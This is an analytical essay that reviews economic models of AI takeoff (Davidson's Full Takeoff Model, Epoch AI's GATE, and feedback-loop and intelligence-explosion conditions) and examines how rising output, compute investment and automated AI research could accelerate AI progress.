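A common objection is that the model has no delay between developing AI and using it. Davidson accepts this but expects only short delays in AI research and chip production, where companies face fewer regulations and don't have to win over customers. He expects much longer delays in the wider economy. In the forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he estimates that AI might go from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them in about three years. He estimates that firms would take about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of tasks to using it for more than 95%, provided that AI does what people want.

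We think this reply defends the model's results for research much better than its results for output. If adoption takes ten years and capabilities take three, most of the extra output will arrive after AI can already do every cognitive task, which is too late to help pay for the training runs that produced that AI.

The estimate of the effective FLOP gap is another weak point. Davidson averaged figures from several kinds of evidence. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest a gap of about two OOMs, while differences between successive language models suggest about five. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an expert who reviewed a draft objected that much of this evidence gives only a minimum for the gap. A comparison within one skill, such as playing Go, leaves out how much harder some jobs are for AI than others. If the figures are all minimums, the estimate should start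 from the largest, not the average.

If the compute needed for full automation stays the same, a larger gap slows takeoff but brings full automation forward, because AI that can do 20% of tasks arrives earlier and has longer to speed up progress. When Davidson varied the gap, each two-year reduction in takeoff time delayed full automation by about three years. The gap also determines how long the economic loop can operate. If only one OOM separates AI that can do 20% of tasks from AI that can do all of them, higher output will have little time to increase training budgets.

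The model's spacing of the easier tasks is also questionable. It calculates their compute requirements from the size of the gap, so making the hardest tasks harder can make the easiest ones easier. If full automation needs 10^39 FLOP instead of 10^36, while 20% automation still needs 10^32, wake-up needs only about a tenth as much compute and arrives more than two years earlier. Davidson argues that tasks which are spread out above 20% are probably spread out below it too. That is reasonable as a general tendency, but the assumption produces an early investment boom in any scenario where the last tasks are very hard.

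The share of tasks automated may also be a poor measure of how close AI is to full automation. Davidson points out that people may already have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that could never have automated the rest. AI could likewise take over 20% of today's tasks without being close to full automation. The model can represent this only by assuming a larger gap between the two.

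The reviewer also questioned the formula for effective compute. In one comparison of language models, the advantage of a newer design over an older one increased with the size of the training run. Extending that result from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP would make the newer design about 150 times more valuable than the simple formula implies. If this holds in general, spending on larger runs is worth somewhat more than the growth identity suggests. However, the estimate extrapolates over 12 orders of magnitude from a single change of design.

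The reviewer suggested testing whether the model, started in 2012, would have predicted the following decade, which nobody had done. He acknowledged that Davidson had partly chosen the parameters to fit that period. He expected reality to differ substantially from the forecast, and compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity. He thought takeoff could come much sooner and faster if a new technique suddenly made existing models far more capable. Davidson gives a large jump of this kind about a 6% chance. His final estimates kept the median takeoff at three years but widened the range, with a 10% chance that it takes less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

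For training budgets, the model's most important omission is the profit motive. It raises spending at fixed rates before and after wake-up, regardless of whether a larger run would earn back its cost. Davidson calls these assumptions "hacky" and accepts that they are a significant weakness. If AI companies could keep only a small part of the value they create, for example because competition passed most of it to customers, they might be unable to raise money for runs much larger than about $5 billion, however much AI added to GWP. Investors could also spend more than the model assumes if they expected very large profits, as they have since 2023. Epoch AI's later model, GATE, replaces the fixed schedule with investment chosen to maximise people's long-run welfare.

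## The GATE model

Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) in March 2025. In the model, a single decision-maker, which economists call a social planner, chooses every year how to divide the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, compute and AI research. The planner spends whatever amount on AI makes people best off over the long run, with no ceiling on that spending and no schedule for reaching one. The results therefore indicate how far AI budgets could rise if they depended only on whether the spending benefits society as a whole.

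GATE also relies more on the economic feedback loop than Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, in which AI workers speed up research directly. Research in GATE depends only on how much the planner spends on it, so AI can speed it up only by giving the planner more output to spend or more reason to spend it on research.

### From money to output and back

In the first of GATE's three modules, money becomes effective compute. The planner can buy chips and data centres, at prices that climb steeply if it expands quickly, or pay for research that improves chips and software. For each kind of research,

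yearly improvement = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × spending^λ

Epoch AI sets the constant θ to match its estimates of progress in 2025, which were 27.5% a year for chips and 70% for software. The exponent φ represents diminishing returns to research, and progress slows further as it nears physical limits. Because the exponent λ is 0.14, doubling research spending speeds up progress by about 10%, and a hundredfold increase doesn't quite double its pace.

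In the second module, the planner divides effective compute between training AI and running it. Training determines which tasks AI can do. It starts with about 10% of them, and nothing more becomes possible until effective compute, C, reaches about 10^30.5 operations. After that, the automation share f rises steadily:

f = 0.1 + 0.15 × (log₁₀ C − 30.5)

Each tenfold increase in C adds 15 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do, and AI can do every task at 10^36.5 operations, a figure Epoch AI took from Cotra's report. Letting a model work on a problem for longer can replace up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute, so the first new tasks become possible with a training run of about 10^28 operations, 200 times the largest run at the start of the simulation.

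The compute left for running AI determines how many AI workers there are. On the easiest task, replacing one person takes 10^15 operations a year, a figure based on early software for reading printed characters. On the hardest, it takes 10^24, about thirty times one estimate of the operations a human brain performs in a year. The compute available at the start could run ten trillion workers on the easiest task, but only ten thousand on the hardest, even if AI had been trained to do it.

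The third module turns work into output:

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

Here K is ordinary capital, such as factories and houses, and A is a constant. T is the combined work of people and AI, which follows the usual task formula with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6. The planner then divides everything the world produces:

Y = consumption + ordinary capital + compute + chip research + software research

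Higher output funds more AI investment at this step, because when Y rises, the planner can spend more on compute and research without anyone consuming less.

Ordinary capital limits output much less in GATE than in Davidson's model, where unlimited AI labour without extra capital would raise output only four- to sixfold. In GATE, a thousandfold increase in T multiplies output by about 90 even if ordinary capital stays fixed.

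### Why the planner invests so much

The planner discounts the future by 5% a year and gives less weight to an extra dollar when people are richer. If someone's consumption doubles, another dollar for that person counts for about 63% less. Together, these assumptions determine how much an investment has to earn:

required return = 5% + 1.45 × growth of consumption per person

At ordinary growth rates, the required return is about 9% a year. If consumption per person grew by 30% a year, the required return would exceed 40%, because people in the future would be so much richer that saving for them at a lower return would hardly be worthwhile.

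AI investment meets this standard because automating all work would be worth so much. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on GATE, argue in *AI and explosive growth redux* that a gain this large could justify huge spending just to reach full automation sooner.

Suppose full automation is ten years away and will be worth $50 trillion a year. With a required return of 9%, bringing it forward by one year is worth about $21 trillion today. A company that could keep only a tenth of that gain would pay at most $2.1 trillion to do so.

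The planner has other advantages over real investors. It knows from the start that AI will eventually be able to do every task, and how much compute each task requires. It never has to borrow money or persuade shareholders, and it has no competitors. It treats the world as a single household, so it doesn't matter who gains from automation and who loses a job. It can also move a large part of the world's output into AI within a year, although expanding that quickly is expensive.

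Epoch AI chose a planner partly to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. *GATE* acknowledges that this may misrepresent the pace of AI progress, since real AI companies don't coordinate their investments to maximise everyone's welfare.

### Default results

According to the *GATE* announcement, with the default settings the planner immediately invests 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, in AI. Potlogea and Ho later put the best level of investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of output. Investment in compute alone may exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times its level when Epoch AI released the model. Most of this spending comes before AI produces much of value.

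Growth accelerates soon afterwards. Potlogea and Ho report that it reaches 23% in 2027, and *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) reports about 30% a year by 2035. Within two decades, the world has enough effective compute to automate most tasks. Potlogea and Ho were surprised that growth could exceed 20% when AI did only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% required AI to do 50% to 70% of them.

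These growth rates depend on very fast automation. In the task formula, going from 10% to 30% automation multiplies T by about 1.9 if AI labour is plentiful. Output then rises by a factor of 1.5 with no extra capital, or 1.9 if capital keeps pace. Growth of 20% a year would produce that increase in two to three and a half years, so sustaining 20% annual growth would require AI to take over another fifth of the world's work in about that time.

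The elasticity of 0.6 also increases the effect of automation. Epoch AI derived it from estimates for capital and labour in the whole economy, which Jones and Tonetti regard as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks. With their value of 0.3, the same automation would multiply T by only 1.4. Potlogea and Ho report that much stronger bottlenecks usually do not prevent large accelerations in the first five years of the simulation, but the AI investment behind those accelerations is far larger than real-world AI investment.

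The developers don't offer the default results as forecasts. Potlogea and Ho consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Ege Erdil, who started the project, wrote in a comment quoted by Cunningham that he did not personally predict average US growth of 30% over the next ten years, and that his timeline for such growth was longer. In April 2025, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work.

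A discussion in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* includes a projection of 10% annual growth by 2035. One speaker expected economists to call this insanely high and AI researchers to call it insanely low.

### A larger share or a larger economy

GATE starts with compute investment of $200 billion a year and world output of $110 trillion, so compute investment is initially 0.18% of output. The table compares raising this share to 10% with ten years of economic growth at different rates.

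| Source of higher compute spending | Spending multiplied by | Increase in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Share rises from 0.18% to 10% | 55 | 1.74 |
| Output grows 3% a year for ten years | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| Output grows 23% a year for ten years | 7.9 | 0.90 |
| Output grows 30% a year for ten years | 14 | 1.14 |

Almost all of the initial rise comes from the larger share, because the planner raises it before output has had time to grow. Even at 30% a year, economic growth would take about 15 years to add as much to spending as the jump in the share. If output grew by 23% to 30% a year for a decade, that growth would account for 34% to 40% of the combined increase in spending.

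However, because of GATE's adjustment costs, the jump in the share increases spending much more than it increases compute purchases. Spending 55 times as much in the first year would buy only about three to five times as much new compute, depending on the assumed size of the existing stock. The planner accepts these costs because earlier automation is so valuable to it. Economic growth raises spending more gradually, while the stock of compute is also growing, so more of that money buys extra chips.

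Once the share has stopped rising, 30% economic growth adds 0.11 OOM a year to spending. Chips improve at about the same rate at the start of the simulation, and software improves about twice as fast. Economic growth would contribute about a quarter of the growth in effective compute, or less if higher research spending sped up chip and software progress. This is close to the 20% that GWP contributes in Davidson's model two years before full automation, even though investment works very differently in the two models.

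### A more cautious version

GATE has three optional settings that make the planner less aggressive or the economy less flexible. Potlogea and Ho tested what happens with all three at once:

- **Research spillovers.** Companies invest too little in research when others can copy the results. To imitate this, the planner counts only a tenth of its research spending when it estimates how much progress the money will buy.
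- **Uncertain investors.** The planner starts with a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks.
- **Labour frictions.** People who lose their work to AI never move to other tasks.

In this version, the world economy grows by 12% a year when AI does 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak. Growth still exceeds 30% around the time AI becomes able to do every task, so the settings slow the feedback loop considerably in the middle of the transition but don't stop it. Ten years of 12% growth would raise a fixed-share ceiling by 0.49 OOM, less than half as much as ten years of 30% growth.

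Research spillovers on their own barely change investment in 2025, partly because the exponent λ is small. Dividing research spending by ten slows progress by only 28%. The spillover setting also doesn't apply to chips and data centres, although companies may be unable to capture the full value of those either. Adding uncertainty has a larger effect. Together, the two settings reduce initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far more than actual spending.

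The test of uncertainty is limited because AI in the simulation always turns out to be as capable as the planner's most optimistic scenario allows. Once AI does more than 30% of tasks, the planner knows that full automation is possible and invests accordingly. Potlogea and Ho measure growth at 40% automation, when the uncertainty is already gone. The setting can delay investment, but the simulation never includes a case where the planner spends trillions on a technology that then stops improving.

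The labour setting, by contrast, is deliberately too pessimistic. Some people would change occupations, and new workers could train for the tasks that remained.

### Reviews and omissions

Epoch AI commissioned a review from the economist Ben Golub, who praised GATE's treatment of technology, particularly its distinction between better chips and better software. He was less satisfied with its single fixed elasticity for the relationship between people and AI. AI might at first do routine work and make experienced staff more valuable, then later replace or supervise them. Golub thought many of GATE's predictions could change if the elasticity changed over time or differed across the economy.

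Golub also questioned Epoch AI's description of AI labour as something the world can accumulate. Companies accumulate chips and algorithms, and turn AI workers on and off as needed. The difference is partly terminology, but it matters because AI labour grows only as fast as companies can build or improve the equipment and software it runs on.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *Comments from Ryan*, thought GATE was better than earlier models at simulating how revenue from AI pays for more chip factories, but objected that it effectively ignored AI that was faster or more capable than people. Such AI might speed up research far more than extra money would, or find quicker ways to build chip factories. When he ran GATE's 95th percentile scenario, progress was much slower than in his own median forecast. He spent only about three hours on the review and skimmed parts of the paper,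 but the paper confirms that this version of GATE does not model AI automating research.

Greenblatt also pointed out that GATE leaves out the compute companies use for research experiments, which he thought was more than they used for either training or useful work. If that is right, the planner can use more compute for training than a real developer with the same budget could.

Other critics think that GATE makes growth too easy. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell and Fradkin (2025) gave 23% world growth in 2027 a chance of about one in a thousand. The two economists noted that growth this fast would have to reach housing, health care and people who mine ore by hand. They also objected that Epoch AI had little evidence for the shape of the curve linking compute to automation. Benzell found it hard to believe that one elasticity could describe every pair of tasks, such as trimming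 a hedge and driving a bus.

Mowshowitz (2025), in *On Not Feeling the AGI*, finds very high growth plausible but worries that GATE leaves out regulatory, legal and social obstacles. A commenter on that post objected that the model has only one consumer good. If AI makes some products very cheap, people may spend more of their income on products that AI has hardly improved, and growth would then depend increasingly on those products. GATE includes a similar effect, because tasks that still need humans limit output in the same way as scarce goods would. But its default settings let AI do every task eventually, so it doesn't include products that people would always prefer a human to provide.

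Two of the omissions that the developers acknowledge directly affect training budgets. First, productivity outside AI never improves, because A is constant. The developers left out such improvements partly because they could make growth accelerate without limit, which the method for finding the best plan cannot easily handle. Including them would make output, and therefore AI investment, grow faster. Second, GATE leaves out the robots and other special equipment that AI would need to do physical work, which makes growth in the model too fast.

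The second is that training in GATE is valuable only because it lets AI do more human tasks or do them with less computation, so the planner stops spending on training once AI can do every task. Real developers would probably keep training larger models to do things that no person can. GATE is therefore useful for studying training budgets on the way to full automation, but not after it.

### Is the world investing too little?

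Potlogea and Ho think GATE provides some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI. If automating all work would be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, they argue, even the largest announced projects might be too small. They admit they can't fully explain why actual investment is so much lower than the planner's. Investors may expect regulation or higher taxes, doubt that AI can do physical work cheaply, or see mistakes in GATE that its developers have missed.

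The last possibility makes the argument much weaker. A large gap between a model and investors' behaviour is evidence against the model as well as the investors, and GATE gives its planner knowledge that no investor has. Golub also pointed out that the best level of investment might be lower than GATE's, because AI could cause serious harm that companies don't have to pay for. Companies may even invest too much if they expect the winner to take most of the market. Potlogea and Ho agree that one should weigh the harms against their argument.

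Since 2024, investment has risen substantially towards the planner's level. The world now spends close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, about five times GATE's starting figure, and this spending has risen from 0.18% of world output to almost 1%. In the United States, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. But the world would still have to spend more than ten times as much on compute to match GATE's default results.

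As in GATE, investment has risen before most of the output has appeared. A fivefold increase in spending is 0.7 OOM, and two years of ordinary economic growth account for only about 0.03 of that. Nearly all of the increase has therefore come from spending a larger share of output on AI. This fits the first stage of GATE's default scenario, but it would also fit an investment boom that ended in disappointment. AI making the whole economy grow several times faster would distinguish GATE's scenario from such a boom, but that stage has not begun.

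## When the loop sustains itself, and faster loops beside it

A feedback loop may speed up growth only briefly. If better AI raises output slightly and the extra output pays for slightly better AI, each round may add less than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong a loop must be for acceleration to be self-sustaining, so that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and other outside inputs stay the same.

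### The strength of a loop

The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. The loop from AI capability to output, then to training compute and back to capability has three links. Cunningham and colleagues assume that compute grows in proportion to output, so that link has an elasticity of one. This leaves

strength = e(Y,C) × e(C,T)

Here e(Y,C) is the percentage by which output Y rises when capability C rises by 1%, and e(C,T) is the percentage by which capability rises when training compute T rises by 1%.

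Suppose the first elasticity is 0.1 and the second is one, so the loop has a strength of 0.1. If someone discovers an algorithm that raises capability by 1%, the extra output pays for another 0.1%, which pays for another 0.01%, and the total gain is about 1.11%. With a strength of 0.5, the total would be 2%. At a strength of one, the rounds stop shrinking and growth continues at a steady rate, and above one, growth accelerates.

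The loop is currently far weaker than in this example. If we measure capability by effective compute, e(C,T) is one, and only the response of output is uncertain. Effective compute has been growing 10.7-fold a year, while AI has added at most 0.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. The elasticity of output with respect to effective compute is therefore at most ln(1.008)/ln(10.7), or about 0.003. It should rise as firms adopt AI and AI takes over more tasks.

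GATE's assumptions give an idea of how far it could rise. In GATE, each tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI do another 15% of tasks. If AI labour is plentiful, displaced workers move to other tasks and ordinary capital grows in step with output, the strength of the loop is

0.065/[(1 − σ) × (1 − f)]

where f is the share of tasks AI does and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

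| Share of tasks AI does | Strength with σ = 0.3 | Strength with σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 1.63 |

On these assumptions, the loop through output and training compute cannot sustain an acceleration by itself until AI does about 84% of all tasks, or 91% with the lower elasticity. Before that point, higher output adds to progress that comes mostly from other sources. The assumptions are generous because they ignore construction delays and any rise in chip prices.

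### Adding the other loops

Better AI can also find better algorithms, which is the software feedback loop. And higher output pays for more than training: it also buys data and the compute that researchers use. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI progress accelerates by itself when all these channels add up to more than one:

e(Ȧ,C) × e(C,A)/q + e(Y,C) × [e(C,T) + e(C,D)] + e(Y,C) × e(C,A) × [e(Ȧ,E) + e(Ȧ,K)]/q > 1

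A is algorithmic efficiency and Ȧ is the rate at which it improves. D here stands for data, E for compute used in experiments and K for compute used to run AI researchers. q equals 1 − e(Ȧ,A). The faster improvements get harder to find, the larger q is.

The first term is the software loop. In the second, output funds training compute and data. In the third, output funds research compute, which then improves algorithms. If AI has no effect on output, only the software loop remains. Because the terms add together, even a weak economic loop could push the total past one if the software loop were just short of it.

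Cunningham and colleagues estimate only the software part of the loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and find that each additional point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. In recent years, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so 15% more effort should eventually yield about 15% more efficiency. The software loop therefore sustains itself if each point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

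They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the evidence that AI made engineers faster was still inconclusive. In a survey this year, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would make the true figure even lower.

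But 9% is an average since early 2025, and recent points may be worth more. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

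We can use these numbers to see what the economic loops might add. A gain of 9% where 15% is necessary gives the software loop a strength of about 0.6. Suppose the elasticity of output is 0.1, as in the first example, and two thirds of research spending goes on compute. Leaving out data, the sum is

0.6 + 0.1 + 0.07 = 0.77

At today's elasticity of output, 0.003, the economic loops add almost nothing to the sum, which stays below one. They would bring it to one if the elasticity were about 0.24, which is within the range in the table above.

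Cunningham and colleagues point out that Y can also stand for a single AI company's revenue. Developers' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If better AI caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be 0.46 and the sum would be about 1.4. Some of it surely came from customers discovering existing products, and a company cannot grow faster than the economy forever. Still, the loop through a company's revenue is probably much stronger today than the loop through GDP.

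### An explosion condition with numbers

Davidson and colleagues estimate a similar condition for the whole economy. In their model, growth becomes explosive if

s + 5h + 0.53g + y > 1

AI does a share s of software research, h of hardware research, g of all other research and y of ordinary production.

To see where the condition comes from, suppose AI labour grows by 1%. Research effort on software then rises by s%, and algorithms eventually improve by s% too. Effort on hardware rises by h%, and computation per dollar improves by five times as much, as in the Full Takeoff Model. Output rises by 0.53g% because of better technology and by y% because AI does more of the work, and people buy proportionally more chips. All four gains increase AI labour. If they add up to more than the original 1%, each round is larger than the last.

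The economic feedback loop is the part that runs through output, 0.53g + y. The table separates it from the other two contributions.

| Automation | Software | Hardware | Through output | Sum | Time until output becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% everywhere | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 1.00 | Threshold |
| 15% everywhere | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 1.13 | 16 years |
| 20% everywhere | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.51 | 9 years |
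| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 1.33 | About 6 years |

The paper's text gives the 9 and 16 years the other way round. We follow a figure caption, because more automation should make the date earlier.

In this model, when automation is the same everywhere, automating hardware research does the most to make explosive growth easier to reach. Higher output also helps, but much less. Without the economic loop, the threshold would rise from 13% to 17%. With only the economic loop, AI would have to do about 65% of both production and general research.

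Fully automating software research gives a sum of exactly one, which is enough for steady growth but not for acceleration. The remaining 5% of automation adds 0.33, about three quarters of it from hardware research. The result is therefore sensitive to the estimated returns to software research. If the weight on s were 0.6 instead of one, the sum would fall to 0.93 and growth would not accelerate.

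The sum is also a poor guide to timing. With 20% automation everywhere, it is higher than with full automation of software research, but output becomes infinite three years later. The date depends on the initial growth rate, and software is already improving quickly.

The condition treats the weights as fixed, although tasks that still need people would shrink them unless automation spread fast enough.

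The model's main limitation for studying training budgets is that it has no training runs. Extra compute provides more AI workers, and those workers can become more capable without anyone spending more on a single run. The simulations also use investment rates that Davidson and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. We therefore think the condition is useful for comparing the loops, but we give the six-year figure little weight as a forecast.

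### Fast loops and strong loops

Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calibration partly because they expect those loops to be slower. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software for the same reason. A company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

If the software loop is strong enough, this difference could make the economic loop almost irrelevant. Chan and colleagues use r, the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above one. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back, the first doubling of software quality would take 4.5 months and each later one about 76% as long as the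 one before. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

Software quality would double eight or nine times in that period, a gain of about 2.6 OOM. An economy growing by 30% a year would raise the ceiling on training budgets by only 0.17 OOM in the same time. Most data centres begun at the start of the period would be unfinished or only just open.

However, r could easily be lower. In two of the three areas, the 90% range includes values below one. Chan and colleagues also warn that the estimates come from a period when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger training runs.

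The slower loops appear more likely to sustain an acceleration. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, considers three loops after AI has automated all the work involved. It gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining an acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for research on chip technology, 80% for chip production, and about 90% for all three together. These odds ignore regulation and other human obstacles.

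For software, Forethought puts r at around one or slightly higher. Estimates range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for some problem-solving software, with image classifiers at 1.4.

For chip technology, it starts from an r of about five and reduces it to three, assuming that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research. It then doubles the figure, because better chips let developers train more capable models as well as run more of them, and finally lowers it to about four because progress will get harder. The doubling is little more than a guess, but r would probably stay above one even without it.

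The argument for chip production is simpler. If robots can build everything that chip production needs, including more robots, then doubling the number of robots doubles what they can build, which gives an r of one. Any improvement in robot technology raises r above one. Scarce minerals could lower r, though Forethought notes that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

Chip production is also the loop closest to the economic loop, since it turns more productive capacity into more compute. Its 80% chance of sustaining an acceleration, the highest of the loops, applies only once robots can build chip factories without people. AI could automate software research long before that, so the chip production loop may be the last to start.

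The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also concentrates on automated AI research. The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, the group's best-known scenario, projects that the world's AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year until December 2027. The leading company's share grows 1.5-fold a year, so its compute grows 3.4-fold. These rates are fixed, so higher economic output does not raise them, which is a reasonable simplification over such a short period. The world's AI compute grew faster than the trend in 2025, but not because AI had enlarged the economy.

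The group's later timelines model also assumes a split of companies' compute between experiments, training and AI workers, whereas GATE calculates the best split between training and running AI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes both GATE and the Full Takeoff Model as showing how automated AI research shortens timelines. That description fits the Full Takeoff Model better than GATE, where AI affects research only through the planner's spending.

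### How long each round takes

The conditions above compare the sizes of successive rounds but leave out how long each round takes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls this duration the generation time and argues that it largely determines how explosive growth can become.

Suppose AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Growth like this, which would reach infinity at a definite date, is called a singularity.

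If every round took two years, only two would fit into those four years. Progress would still be finite at the end, however much each round added. The same is true if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum, even a single day. A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough.

Many economic models, including the one by Davidson and colleagues, treat growth as continuous, with no minimum time for a round. In such models, growth that keeps accelerating usually leads to a singularity. Ord shows that if each round takes some minimum time, growth can keep accelerating for as long as the model applies without reaching infinity, and he thinks this outcome is more likely.

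Few people expect anything real to become infinite, so generation time matters in practice because it affects how fast growth becomes before something stops it. Ord thinks the time each round takes will fall as machines take over from people, and then level off. If each round also raises capability by a fixed percentage, growth will accelerate for a while and then settle at a high, steady rate.

Each round of a loop that runs through factories could take years at minimum. Ord's slowest example, developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography (the process that prints the smallest features on advanced chips), could take decades. An advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build. If each five-year round doubled the supply of compute, the supply would grow by 15% a year. If each round raised it tenfold, it would grow by 58% a year.

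Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. If a software round took three months, 20 would fit into five years. If each round improved algorithms by only 10%, the total gain would be almost sevenfold, or 0.83 OOM, compared with 0.30 OOM from one factory round that doubled compute.

This casts further doubt on the six-year result. Steady growth in that scenario can come from software alone, but the acceleration depends mainly on better hardware. Six years is enough time to build only about one new generation of chip factories. New chip designs for existing factories would arrive sooner, and robots might shorten construction, so hardware could still speed up growth considerably. But hardware could not respond continuously, as the model assumes it does.

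Ord also warns that no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth will reach a singularity. An elasticity above one is evidence that it will, but the elasticity can change later, and growth near the threshold is extremely sensitive to small differences. For software, r is somewhere around one, and current measurements are too rough to show whether it is above or below that.

### Whether software can improve without more compute

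The software loop can run faster than the economic loop only if it keeps working on a nearly fixed stock of chips. It might not, for example if millions of AI researchers couldn't find enough useful work to do at the same time.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that models of automated research usually leave out the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to test one change before they can design the next. AI researchers also have to wait for experiments and avoid repeating each other's work. Better coordination tools let more of them work usefully at once, but developing those tools is itself research.

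The outcome depends on how quickly these tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual models are right. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. Trammell doesn't know which case is most likely, and says researchers have barely studied the question.

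Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by the research organisation METR that gives some support to his concern. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing improvements. The result comes from one task and one run of the agents, so it is weak evidence about better models or larger teams.

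Algorithmic progress may also depend directly on compute. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large training run. Nobody yet knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion, according to Chan and colleagues.

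In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, which rules out a singularity from software alone. In their model, the length of tasks that AI can complete grows in proportion to compute, so a slowdown in compute would slow capabilities too. Their evidence is that compute and task length both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. But two quantities can grow steadily together without one causing the other, so this does not show that algorithms would stop improving if compute stopped growing.

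Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how algorithms could depend on the size of a training run:

C = min(A, T) × T

Capability C equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency A and T. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A alone changes nothing, because the better algorithms work only in larger runs. If T then doubles too, capability rises to 40,000.

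When algorithms are ahead of compute in this way, 1% more compute raises capability by 2%, so the economic loop in the first example would double in strength, from 0.1 to 0.2. The software loop would contribute nothing until someone paid for larger runs.

The real relationship is probably less extreme. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales and 1.5-fold at small ones. Researchers may have looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as academic labs already do. A shortage of compute might then slow the software loop without stopping it.
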